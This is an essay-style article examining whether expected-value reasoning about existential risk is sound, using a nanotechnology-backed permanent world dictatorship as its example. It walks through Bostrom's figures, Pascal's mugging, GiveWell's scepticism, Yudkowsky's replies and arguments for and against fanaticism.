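# World dictatorship and advanced nanotechnology as a challenge to expected-value reasoning about existential risk

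## The two scenarios and the expected-value argument

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million lives, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 1,000 lives. Anyone who chooses by expected value will prefer it to a project that is certain to save 900 people, even though the first project has a 999 in 1,000 chance of saving nobody.

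The method becomes contentious when a possible outcome is enormously bad. Suppose that losing humanity's whole future counts as losing 10¹⁶ lives. A scenario with very little evidence behind it can then outweigh everything else in the calculation, unless its probability is correspondingly tiny. One such scenario is a dictator who conquers the world with advanced nanotechnology and can never be removed. Some philosophers would act on the result anyway, while others take such cases as a sign that something has gone wrong with the calculation.

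### Why a tyranny can count alongside extinction

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world dictatorship can meet the second condition. People might live under it for a million years, but if the regime prevented nearly everything they could otherwise have become or built, most of what was at stake would be lost.

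Whether a world dictatorship is an existential catastrophe depends almost entirely on how long it lasts. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade as an "endurable" risk, along with a conventional world war, because humanity could eventually recover from either, extremely horrible as they would be. The same regime would be an existential catastrophe if it never ended. For this argument, a lasting world dictatorship is rule over the whole world by one person or group that nobody can remove for a very long time.

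"Risk" in this literature also depends on the available evidence. Bostrom treats probability as the degree of belief that this evidence supports. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. A scenario can therefore enter the expected-value sum before anyone has shown it to be physically possible, as long as nobody has ruled it out.

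### Assemblers, grey goo and the irremovable ruler

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. Most of what is now called "nanotechnology", such as fine particles and thin coatings, is much more modest. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the proposal in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He started from the ribosome, the part of a living cell that uses genetic instructions to link amino acids into proteins. He argued that since cells already contain programmable molecular machinery, engineers could learn to design their own protein machines, use those to build tougher machines out of other materials, and eventually make devices he called assemblers, which could bond atoms in almost any stable pattern. An assembler could build nearly anything that natural law allows, including more assemblers. Whether such machines can work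 is still disputed.

Assemblers were frightening because they could copy themselves. Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat anything and would spread like pollen, reducing the living world to dust within days. In this scenario, known as grey goo, self-copying machines get loose and consume the biosphere, even if nobody intends harm.

Drexler later played down the grey goo scenario. In June 2004 he published a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology* arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines (*Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*, 2004), and in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'* he called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) described factories as small as a desktop instead of free-roaming assemblers, and estimated that a 10-kilogram factory could make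 10 kilograms of products in hours or less. If a factory can make another factory, its owner could have a great many within weeks and use them all to make weapons. An accident therefore looks much less likely, but deliberate use by someone who wants power looks about as easy as before.

Drexler had already given that use its own section, "Engines of Power", in the 1986 book. He argued that a state that got assemblers first could copy existing weapons in better materials and in vast numbers, building a decisive military force with unprecedented speed. Unlike nuclear weapons, which can only blast things, nanomachines and advanced AI systems could, he wrote, be used to "infiltrate, seize, change, and govern a territory or a world".

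Drexler described several ways nanotechnology could let a ruler govern without risk of removal. Tiny surveillance devices could fill the human environment and software could interpret the speech they picked up, so the state would no longer need half the population to spy on the other half. Machines designed to repair cells could instead tranquilize or lobotomize whole populations cheaply. Rulers have always needed people to farm, build and fight, which gives the people some power over them, but a state with assemblers and capable robots could do without its workers. Drexler found a bleak consolation in this, since a regime able to enslave everyone biologically would more likely kill them. On that view, the tyranny and extinction scenarios are less distinct than they first appear.

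He did not claim that such a regime would last forever. That part of the scenario comes from Bostrom.

### The two dangers in Bostrom's 2002 list

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom sorts existential risks into four groups by outcome. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but never reaches a "posthuman" stage, meaning a society of people whom technology has greatly enhanced. In a "shriek", a posthuman society arises, but it is only a small part of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", everything people value slowly decays after the posthuman stage is reached.

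Bostrom put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the bangs, above nuclear war. He ordered that list roughly by how probable he thought each item was as a cause of extinction, though he offered the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. He argued that a destructive self-copying machine looks considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against one, so there would probably be a period of vulnerability. The machines would also be hard to regulate, since they need neither rare isotopes nor large, conspicuous plants. Even with defences in place, two rival states might each have strong reasons to arm quickly and strike first. Accidental grey goo comes sixth. He thought careful engineers could prevent it, for instance by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild.

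World government appears in two of Bostrom's categories of existential risk. A religious or ecological movement that came to dominate the world and froze technological progress would be a crunch, if surveillance or mind control made it impossible to overthrow. A repressive regime that had posthuman technology but chose to realize only a small part of the good it could do would be a shriek. Bostrom judged crunches as a group much less probable than bangs, and said that shrieks have "substantial probability".

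Bostrom describes a repressive regime that gains power by controlling the first superintelligent machine, so the dictator with nanotechnology is not a single entry in the list. That scenario combines Drexler's means of conquest with Bostrom's unshakeable regime, and the combination can't be more probable than either part. Still, a decade later Bostrom named both "advanced molecular nanotechnology" and "totalitarianism" among the risks he feared researchers would neglect in favour of minor ones that are easier to study.

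### The multiplication

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argued for putting existential risks ahead of other causes and tried to estimate what an existential catastrophe would destroy. He began with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors of the first could still have a billion years of history ahead of them.

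Bostrom estimated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there is room for 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each.

The worth of a precaution is then the size of the future multiplied by the change that the precaution makes to the probability of losing it. (This is the *change* in probability, which may be far smaller than the probability of the catastrophe itself.) Bostrom took a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻² and a millionth is 10⁻⁶, so the reduction is 10⁻⁸, and

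10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

A barely perceptible reduction in risk comes out equal to saving a hundred million people.

This cautious version leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. With those included, Bostrom's lower bound rises to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. The figure relies on an estimate by the futurist Robert Bradbury that one star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second. Bostrom allowed 10¹⁷ per second for a human brain, so a single star could run 10²⁵ minds at once. Bradbury's estimate assumes efficient computers "built with advanced nanotechnology". The speculative technology is therefore both a leading way to lose the future and the source of most of the value that the future is supposed to hold.

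Bostrom's most quoted sentence uses this larger number. Give the estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he wrote, and reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" is still worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. The double "billionth" belongs there, and anyone who drops one of them in quotation changes the result by a factor of a billion. The reduction is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰, which gives

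0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

But a hundred billion times a billion is 10²⁰, so the published sentence understates the result by a factor of ten billion. Reading "billion" in the old British sense of a million million doesn't remove the discrepancy, because the calculation then gives 10²⁴ and the published figure becomes 10²⁶. The error doesn't weaken the argument, since the corrected figure favours it even more, but it suggests how unreliable intuition is with numbers of this size.

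The two versions require readers to judge reductions in risk of very different sizes. To match the certain rescue of a billion people, a precaution has to cut the risk by one in ten million if the future holds 10¹⁶ lives. If it holds 10⁵², with the 1 per cent discount, a cut of 10⁻⁴¹ is enough. One in ten million is a fairly familiar probability, but nobody has any experience of judging what would or wouldn't change the odds of something by 10⁻⁴¹.

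Bostrom hedged his conclusion, writing that one "might consequently argue" that the tiniest reduction in existential risk beats any ordinary good. He added that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its side effects on existential risk, for better or worse, than through the lives saved. As a practical guide, he proposed "maxipok", which means maximizing the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, but he called it at best a rule of thumb. A recent reply, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), disputes a stronger form of the principle, on which existential risk should be the sole priority for altruists who care equally about all times. It argues that many actions can substantially shape the long-term future in other ways, though it grants that an exclusive focus on existential risk would be justified if likely futures were dichotomous in value.

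### What the argument assumes

Bostrom openly stated most of his premises, including that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, explains that on this view, creating a person who will have fifty happy years is just as good as giving fifty more happy years to someone already alive. Many people reject that. If only those who exist now count, the 10¹⁶ lives at stake shrink to the present population, and the extraordinary leverage disappears.

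Bostrom also assumed that value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. The calculation works only if this holds for as many as 10⁵² lives. If each extra life added less to the total, or if there were a limit to how good a future could be, multiplying the value of one life by the number of lives would not give the value of the future.

Applying the calculation to a tyranny also requires a judgement about how much value survives under the regime. If 1 per cent survives, the loss is 99 per cent of the loss from extinction, and with numbers this large the two can be treated as equivalent. If life under the regime were worse than no life at all, the loss would be greater than from extinction. Bostrom mentioned the possibility of outcomes worse than death in a note and set it aside.

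The remaining premise, which Bostrom left unstated, is that whoever acts on the sum is neutral about risk, caring only about the expected number of lives and not about how the chances are spread. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between saving 1,000 people for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million, and stays indifferent when the chance falls to 10⁻²⁰ and the number of people saved grows to match. Bostrom acknowledged in another note that ethical theories that add up value have "important unresolved issues" with infinite values and extremely small chances, but he left those issues out of the paper.

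## The objection that speculative scenarios take over the calculation

A risk-neutral agent will accept any chance of success, however small, if enough is at stake. Critics of expected-value reasoning object that enough can always be at stake, because whoever describes a scenario also chooses how large it is. The objection has four premises:

1. Anyone can raise the stakes of a scenario by changing its description, without finding any new evidence for it.
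2. Nobody can honestly give a scenario a probability of zero unless they can rule it out completely.
3. The stakes can grow faster than the probability shrinks.
4. People should do whatever has the highest expected value, however small the probabilities in the sum.

If all four premises are true, a scenario with almost no evidence behind it can determine what people ought to do. Most people think it shouldn't, so they have to reject at least one premise, and much of the disagreement is over which one.

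The scenario of a lasting world dictatorship is easy to inflate in this way. Suppose one version of the regime lasts a thousand years and another lasts a million. Describing the longer version takes no more evidence, and about a thousand times as much is at stake. The longer version is less probable, since a regime must survive its first thousand years to reach a million. But it still adds more to the sum unless it is over a thousand times less probable, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish a factor of 500 from a factor of 5,000.

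Leaving the scenario out altogether would mean giving it a probability of zero, which is a strong claim because no evidence could then raise that probability. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, multiplies the old probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the new evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Someone who gave zero probability to a dictatorship with advanced nanotechnology would have to keep it at zero even if they lived under one.

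### Pascal's mugging

The premise that stakes can grow faster than their probability shrinks comes from a thought experiment. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, showed that a similar problem arises without infinity. He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets it.

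The arrows are a compact way of writing enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. The stranger's number has a fourth arrow, which makes it far larger still.

The number 3↑↑↑↑3 takes very few symbols to write, which matters under Solomonoff induction. This formal version of the principle that simpler explanations are more likely gives a hypothesis a starting probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates it. Each extra bit halves the probability, but adding an arrow to the number takes only a few bits, so it lowers the probability by a modest factor while multiplying the victims beyond comprehension. Yudkowsky accepted that magic powers would need a long program and so start out wildly improbable.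 But he argued that even if the probability had as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give roughly 3↑↑↑↑3.

People often answer Pascal's original wager by pointing out that there are many possible gods, including one who rewards only atheists, so the infinite rewards cancel. This reply works less well when the stakes are finite. Perhaps paying the stranger is almost as likely to kill the victims as to save them, but any difference between the two probabilities is multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that the probabilities might differ because people keep their word slightly more often than chance would predict.

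Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than give the mugger the five dollars, but he couldn't find the faulty step in the argument. He considered assigning lower probabilities to hypotheses that require a lot of computation. That would block the mugger's argument, but it might also imply that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since such a universe would take less computation.

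A 2018 essay on tiny probabilities and vast benefits explains why it is hard to maintain that the probability is small enough to cancel the stakes. Imagine that a hole opens in the sky, the stranger pulls his victim through a portal, and days of adventures seem to confirm his story. If the victim would eventually believe him, Bayes's rule limits how sceptical the victim can have been at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a hallucination lasting several days is one in a million, and that the chance of its taking exactly this form is 10⁻³⁰. The probability of hallucinating the adventure is then 10⁻³⁶. The stranger's story can become more probable than hallucination only if its starting probability was higher than 10⁻³⁶, which is nowhere near small enough to cancel 3↑↑↑↑3. A sceptic can answer that the adventures would confirm the stranger's powers but not the number of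 his victims, because nobody could count them.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue that shows how the mugger gets his victim to name a probability. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep this promise at 1 in 1,000. He still has a good defence when the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. He doubts that the man has 20,000 livres, so he lowers the probability.

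It fails when the mugger claims magical powers that can deliver any finite reward. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers *and* would honour any promise, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. His wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 days.

Pascal hands over his wallet. His mistake, if it is one, is to assign one probability to every possible promise and then let the mugger name the reward. If he lowered the probability in proportion to the reward, no offer would be worth taking. Several proposed rules would require him to do this, though they have drawbacks.

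The problem may be worse than one speculative scenario dominating the calculation. Suppose each scenario in an endless series is a tenth as probable as the one before it but has a hundred times as much at stake. Each then adds ten times as much to the sum as the one before, so the sum never converges. No single scenario dominates, because a less probable one later in the series always outweighs it. If every action has some chance of leading to such a series, expected value can't rank the actions.

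### A mugger who cites the literature

Pascal's mugging involves magic, which few defenders of work on existential risk believe in. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) is a sequel without magic, so it can't be dismissed for that reason. A stranger in a pub asks one of Pascal's descendants to buy him a pint, and supports the request with academic work on humanity's future, including Bostrom's 2013 paper. The descendant accepts, based on this work, that the Earth could support another ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) lives.

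The stranger explains that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes the beer also develops vaccines, and it is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. If that part is true, he gives the story about the brewery one in a million. Together these make 10⁻¹⁵, and

10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10 lives

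for the price of a pint. He objects that humanity will almost certainly die out from something else before the billion years are over, and puts the chance of that at 99 per cent. This divides the result by a hundred, but a tenth of a life is still about 2,000 days. (The stranger says 200, a slip that undersells his case.) The discount is also too harsh, because it ignores everyone who would live between the plague and the later disaster. The descendant buys the drink.

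Bostrom's cautious calculation has the same form, but it multiplies 10¹⁶ lives by a 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk, whereas Balfour's character multiplies them by 10⁻¹⁵. The method has no threshold that separates taking a sensible precaution from giving away a free pint.

The stranger's parting warning is more troubling because it doesn't require anyone to make threats. Every ordinary choice has some chance of affecting whether humanity survives. Driving to one grocery shop might mean colliding with an envoy who is about to secure a peace treaty. The descendant replies that this shop uses calming blue packaging, while the other uses a fierce orange that might one day provoke an important politician into a rash decision. He hopes that such stories cancel out, so that he can shop where he likes. The stranger points out that they would have to cancel exactly. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a difference of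 10⁻¹⁴ in the probability of survival is worth a hundred lives, which far outweighs any difference in the price or quality of the groceries.

Anyone who follows expected value therefore has to guess at such differences constantly or give a reason for ignoring them. The stranger mentions the obvious alternative of no longer maximizing expected utility, but the descendant is too proud of his family tradition to consider it.

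### The $20 million request

In January 2026 a satirist on an online forum tried the same calculation on nanotechnology. The post recalls that some futurists had wanted to rush the development of "friendly" AI, meaning AI that is reliably good for humanity, as a defence against grey goo. It then pretends to agree with them. It takes Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives and supposes that the rush has only a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving them:

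10⁵² × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹² lives.

The post puts the cost of saving a life through ordinary charity at $3,000, so saving a trillion lives would justify spending $3 quadrillion, more than twenty times what the world produces in a year. The post adds that if there is any chance that the number of future lives is infinite, we should be willing to spend an infinite amount.

The author then asks for money, claiming at least a 10⁻⁴⁸ chance of creating friendly AI within twenty years on a budget of $1 million a year. (The preferred methods of payment are cryptocurrency and a Swiss bank account.) The expected benefit is

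10⁵² × 10⁻⁴⁸ = 10⁴ lives,

which is worth $30 million at $3,000 each. The author wants at most $20 million, which would save only about 6,700 people through ordinary charity. On these figures, a donor who maximizes expected value should pay.

The donor's decision also depends absurdly on the exponent. At 10⁻⁴⁹, the project saves an expected 1,000 lives, worth $3 million, and the donor should refuse, yet nobody could give a reason for believing one exponent over the other.

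Someone who would follow expected value even in this case can still refuse to fund the author. The post switches from the chance of preventing extinction to the chance of building friendly AI, and these would be equal only if humanity were certain to go extinct without the author's project and certain to flourish with it. The donor could also give the money to a better project. A research group with a one-in-a-billion chance of making the same difference would do 10³⁹ times as much expected good. But if the probability really were 10⁻⁴⁸ and no better project existed, this donor would have to donate, and some philosophers accept that conclusion because of theorems about tiny probabilities.

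People who distrust fragile estimates object to the phrase "at least" because it turns a vague feeling that nothing is impossible into a number, which is then multiplied as though someone had measured it. A commenter on the satire made a similar point about debates over AI risk, where informal arguments can seem reliable because of the mathematics around them. A critic who wants scenarios to be testable would object earlier in the calculation, since no observation could show that the chance is 10⁻⁴⁸ rather than 10⁻³⁰.

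Others worry that the author who gets the money also chooses the exponent. The author could have said 10⁻⁴⁷ and justified a request for up to $300 million. A donor known to pay on these terms can expect many such requests. One remedy is a threshold rule that treats 10⁻⁴⁸ as zero. Those who believe there is a limit to how good a future can be would instead reject multiplying by 10⁵², since they think 10⁵² lives need not be worth 10⁵² times as much as one.

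### GiveWell's refusal

The argument that the post mocks had real supporters. Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took notes on his conversation that February with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute, which spent about $500,000 a year, aimed to ensure that someone would build friendly AI before anyone built a dangerous kind. Some people had told Karnofsky that he need not believe in its team or approach, because the project was worthwhile "even at an infinitesimal probability of success". He replied that he saw this as a Pascal's mugging and didn't accept it.

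Later that year, Karnofsky reported in *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* that GiveWell had met "numerous people" who made this kind of case for charities that work to prevent human extinction.

Karnofsky refused mainly because he doubted that the institute would help, and his refusal had little to do with the probability of a catastrophe. In the 2011 conversation he agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that creating friendly AI first would be astronomically beneficial. But he wanted to see evidence of unusual ability, such as patents, publications or commercially viable inventions, and he noticed that the people best placed to judge the institute's arguments mostly ignored them.

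The institute's representatives said that they agreed with Karnofsky about Pascal's mugging and did not invoke it themselves, though others might on their behalf. They were pursuing academic publications but were less sure about patents and inventions, because releasing general knowledge about how to build AI might make things worse. Karnofsky thought that they could develop something harmless, such as translation software. The institute's worry is understandable, but it left donors with less evidence about the disputed probability.

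### The reply that the risks are probable

In a comment on *People neglect small probability events* (2011), Yudkowsky said he kept telling people at the institute not to defend their work by saying that a small probability is still worth addressing. He thought this defense sounded like an attempt to shut down debate about the probability, and like something people say when their argument is weak. In his view, the existential risk from AI was "not under 5%", and anyone who claimed otherwise deserved a direct answer.

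Yudkowsky (2013) set out his position more fully in a later essay, *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*. He rejected all reasoning that multiplies tiny probabilities by large impacts when it comes to existential risk. He thought that anyone who plans their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge benefit is almost certainly doomed in practice. He also argued that several powerful technologies were on the way, so if one danger had only a tiny chance of deciding the fate of the world, another should have a larger chance and deserve the effort more.

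The essay also explains how probability estimates can be too low. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard tried to interest Enrico Fermi in the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi called it a "remote possibility", and when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it.

Yudkowsky took this exchange as a warning about how easily people can produce low probabilities, although it seems to support multiplying a low probability by a large impact. Fermi had no physical reason to go as low as ten per cent, because a chain reaction was the natural projection from what physicists already knew. Yudkowsky suspected that Fermi made the figure up to sound suitably sceptical, and that he would have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand, if he had anticipated Rabi's reply. A rule against acting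 on tiny probabilities is therefore dangerous when the person applying it can always produce one. One easy way is to list everything that must go right for a scenario to happen and leave out the alternative routes to it. Another is to group the person giving the warning with people who think that the fate of the world depends on them.

Yudkowsky applied the lesson to molecular nanotechnology. He argued that current physical models imply it ought to work, so if it fails, scientists will have learned a new fact of physics, and that lowering its probability because it sounds wild would repeat Fermi's mistake. Even if he is right about the physics, his argument only supports a probability that the machines would work. A lasting world dictatorship also requires someone to conquer the world with them and build a regime that nobody can remove.

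The reply is a good answer to anyone who assumes that speculative dangers must be improbable. But it makes the whole case depend on the probability estimate, and such estimates have been both too high and too low. In 1999 Yudkowsky himself gave humanity no more than a 30 per cent chance of survival and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Humanity's survival doesn't refute the 30 per cent estimate, since unlikely things happen, but the technology for such a war still doesn't exist.

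### The difference one donation makes

A catastrophe can be probable while the chance that a particular donation prevents it is tiny. Yudkowsky addressed this in a comment headed *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. He was responding to a video that estimated the value of research on safe AI with a chain of four probabilities:

- 80 per cent that someone eventually builds advanced AI;
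- 80 per cent that, without safeguards, it kills everyone;
- 40 per cent that people manage to develop safeguards;
- 30 per cent that current work is the reason they manage.

The product is 7.7 per cent, which the video gave as 7. Yudkowsky disputed some of the inputs but thought the result was clearly not a Pascal's wager, since people start internet companies at similar odds. He also said he would not undertake a long-term project on a chance as low as 1 in 2,000.

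A single contribution to such a project adds much less than 7 per cent to the probability of a good outcome. Yudkowsky answered that the same is true of every large effort that either succeeds or fails. In his view, an argument becomes Pascal's wager only when the whole route to a good outcome has a tiny probability and someone uses the size of the payoff to end the discussion.

A critic in the same exchange objected to the last step of the argument. The 30 per cent figure is valid in the calculation only if humanity would survive if donors fund the institute and perish if they don't. It isn't enough for the institute's work to have contributed to the eventual success. The critic doubted that any donor could be so confident of having picked the right organization.

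Rough arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose the institute spends $500,000 a year for twenty years, or $10 million, and each dollar adds equally to its chance of success. A gift of $1,000 is then a ten-thousandth of the total and contributes a ten-thousandth of the 7.7 per cent, or about 1 in 130,000. With seven billion people alive, that comes to roughly 54,000 expected lives, not counting future people. If the 30 per cent is changed to one in a million, the same gift saves an expected 0.18 lives among people now alive, about half of what it would achieve through ordinary charity at $3,000 a life. Including the 10¹⁶ future lives raises the figure to about 256,000.

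The probability of the catastrophe is 64 per cent in both versions. A donor who accepts the optimistic estimate has reason to give even without counting the distant future. With the pessimistic estimate, the gift looks worthwhile only because of the size of the future, so Karnofsky's complaint applies in full.

### Elections and pooled effort

In politics, people don't object to small probabilities of making a difference. Wiblin's *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either* put the chance that one campaign volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People argue about whether the candidates differ enough to justify the effort, but Wiblin had never heard anyone dismiss campaigning merely because it offers a low probability of a high payoff.

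He guessed that a talented person who spent a lifetime trying to avert a global catastrophe would have a chance of success "only an order of magnitude or two" lower. That gives a range from one in a million to one in a billion, with a payoff many orders of magnitude larger. Wiblin saw no point between the two cases where expected value should stop being trustworthy. A cut-off would also have the odd result that one person whose chance fell just below it would have to abandon the project, while a hundred people with about a hundred times the chance between them could go ahead.

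However, the two probabilities don't have the same kind of support. Elections happen regularly, and anyone can compare the margins with the number of volunteers. Nobody has a record of averted extinctions, and Wiblin offered his figure as a guess. His comparison shows that a probability shouldn't be dismissed just because it is small, but it doesn't show that an unsupported one is about right.

The 2018 essay on tiny probabilities argues that mainstream efforts to protect the long-term future "shelter within the herd" of ordinary behaviour, because any principle that condemns them is likely to condemn wearing a seat belt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors as well. The essay accepts that this defence has limits. It rejects as naive the view that preventing extinction should come first even at odds of one in a quadrillion, and as equally naive the view that everyone who works on the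 long-term future is the victim of a Pascal's mugging.

A commenter on the essay proposed a test that helps locate those limits. Suppose humanity spends $70 billion over twenty years on reducing existential risk, in ten million grants of $7,000. If each grant has an independent 1 in 10 million chance of averting extinction, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. If each has a 1 in a trillion chance, that falls to about 1 in 100,000. The same $70 billion would pay for 3,500 projects like the satirist's, with a combined chance of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

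This test makes Yudkowsky's idea of a "whole route" more concrete, and it avoids Wiblin's odd result by judging the hundred people together from the start. The commenter didn't explain why $70 billion is the right amount to pool and admitted that the scale was fairly arbitrary. A precaution against a nanotechnological tyranny might pass if it belongs to a broad effort with a realistic chance of success, but it fails if the only argument for it is that, with 10⁵² lives at stake, a 10⁻⁴¹ cut in the risk is worth a hundred billion lives.

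### The probability of the long future

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a more recent version of Yudkowsky's reply, reports that people who work on AI safety give probabilities of extinction within ten years such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent. The author's own estimate is nearer 1 per cent, which is still about the chance that a person has red hair. The author considers it silly both to demand action because of a 1 in a sextillion chance of influencing the future and to dismiss all work on existential risk as though it depended on such a chance.

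A commenter on the post replied that critics accept that extinction may be likely, but doubt that the future will contain the vast numbers of people who would make preventing it worth more than everything else. That is the small probability they have in mind, and a high risk of extinction makes it smaller.

A continuing risk of extinction greatly reduces the expected number of lives that a precaution secures. Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ lives assumes a billion people alive at a time for ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to last only about ten centuries. A precaution that gets it safely through the present century then secures around 10¹⁰ lives on average, a millionth of the original figure. That is still more than the number of people now alive, so preventing extinction remains extremely important, but it no longer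 automatically outweighs every other good.

A defender can answer that the danger is temporary, and that humanity will be much safer once it has learned to control its new technologies. But the expected number of future lives comes close to 10¹⁶ only if the risk falls almost to zero and stays there for millions of centuries, and a one-in-ten chance of extinction this century is no evidence that it will.

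## The case for following expected value even at tiny odds

A smaller estimate of the future makes tiny probabilities less important, but it doesn't settle what to do when the stakes are large enough to offset them. Some philosophers think people should then take the gamble, however long the odds, a view decision theorists call fanaticism. On this view, for any sure good, however great, and any probability above zero, however small, some finite prize is so large that the chance of winning it is better than the sure good.

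*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives the example of a donor with $2,000 and two charities to choose from. One would certainly use the money to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies whether positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, could run the computations of human minds. A donation to it has a minuscule chance of making the research succeed and bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and it would still do so if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

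Wilkinson's intuition is against funding the research, but he thinks a principled refusal has worse consequences than acceptance. His arguments don't assume that people should maximize expected value, so they also apply to critics who reject that rule.

### A chain of attractive trades

Wilkinson's simplest argument, which he credits to the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead, reaches fanaticism by small steps. A 90 per cent chance of saving ten lives seems better than saving one life for certain. An 81 per cent chance of saving a hundred seems better still. Suppose that each further trade cuts the probability by a tenth and multiplies the prize by ten:

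| Trades made | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | certain | 1 |
| 1 | 90 per cent | 10 |
| 2 | 81 per cent | 100 |
| 22 | just under 1 in 10 | 10²² |
| 197 | just under 1 in a billion | 10¹⁹⁷ |
| 875 | just under 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁸⁷⁵ |

If every trade is an improvement, the last gamble is better than the certain rescue at the start. Wilkinson cuts the probability by only a millionth at a time, which makes each trade look even better and the chain of trades much longer.

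The argument needs a premise called Minimal Trade-Offs. It says that there is some fixed proportion by which the probability of any prize can be cut, with a large enough increase in the prize always making up for the cut. The proportion has to be fixed because, if the cuts could shrink, the probability might go from 1 to 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on without ever reaching 1/2.

Anyone who rejects Minimal Trade-Offs has to say that, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in probability. This would be true if there were a limit to how good an outcome could be. Wilkinson concedes that some people will have little trouble accepting this implication. But it is hard to say where the trades stop being good, because nothing about the probabilities marks a boundary.

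The argument also needs transitivity, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Without it, someone could consider each of the 875 trades an improvement and still prefer the certain rescue to the final gamble. But if they had to choose among all 876 options at once, any choice would be worse than some other option, because each option before the last is worse than the one after it, and the last is worse than the first.

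### Recklessness, timidity and intransitivity

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) tell a similar story about a dying person. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 exchanges, she holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years. It has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and she dies that night.

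They show that every theory about the value of uncertain prospects must have at least one of these properties:

- **Recklessness**, which is almost exactly what Wilkinson calls fanaticism.
- **Timidity**, which means that in some cases no increase in a payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability, however strictly one defines "slight".
- **Intransitivity**, which means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

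If a theory isn't timid, anyone who starts with a sure payoff can find a series of larger but slightly less probable payoffs, each better than the one before, ending at any probability above zero, however small. If the theory is also transitive, the last payoff is better than the sure one, so the theory is reckless.

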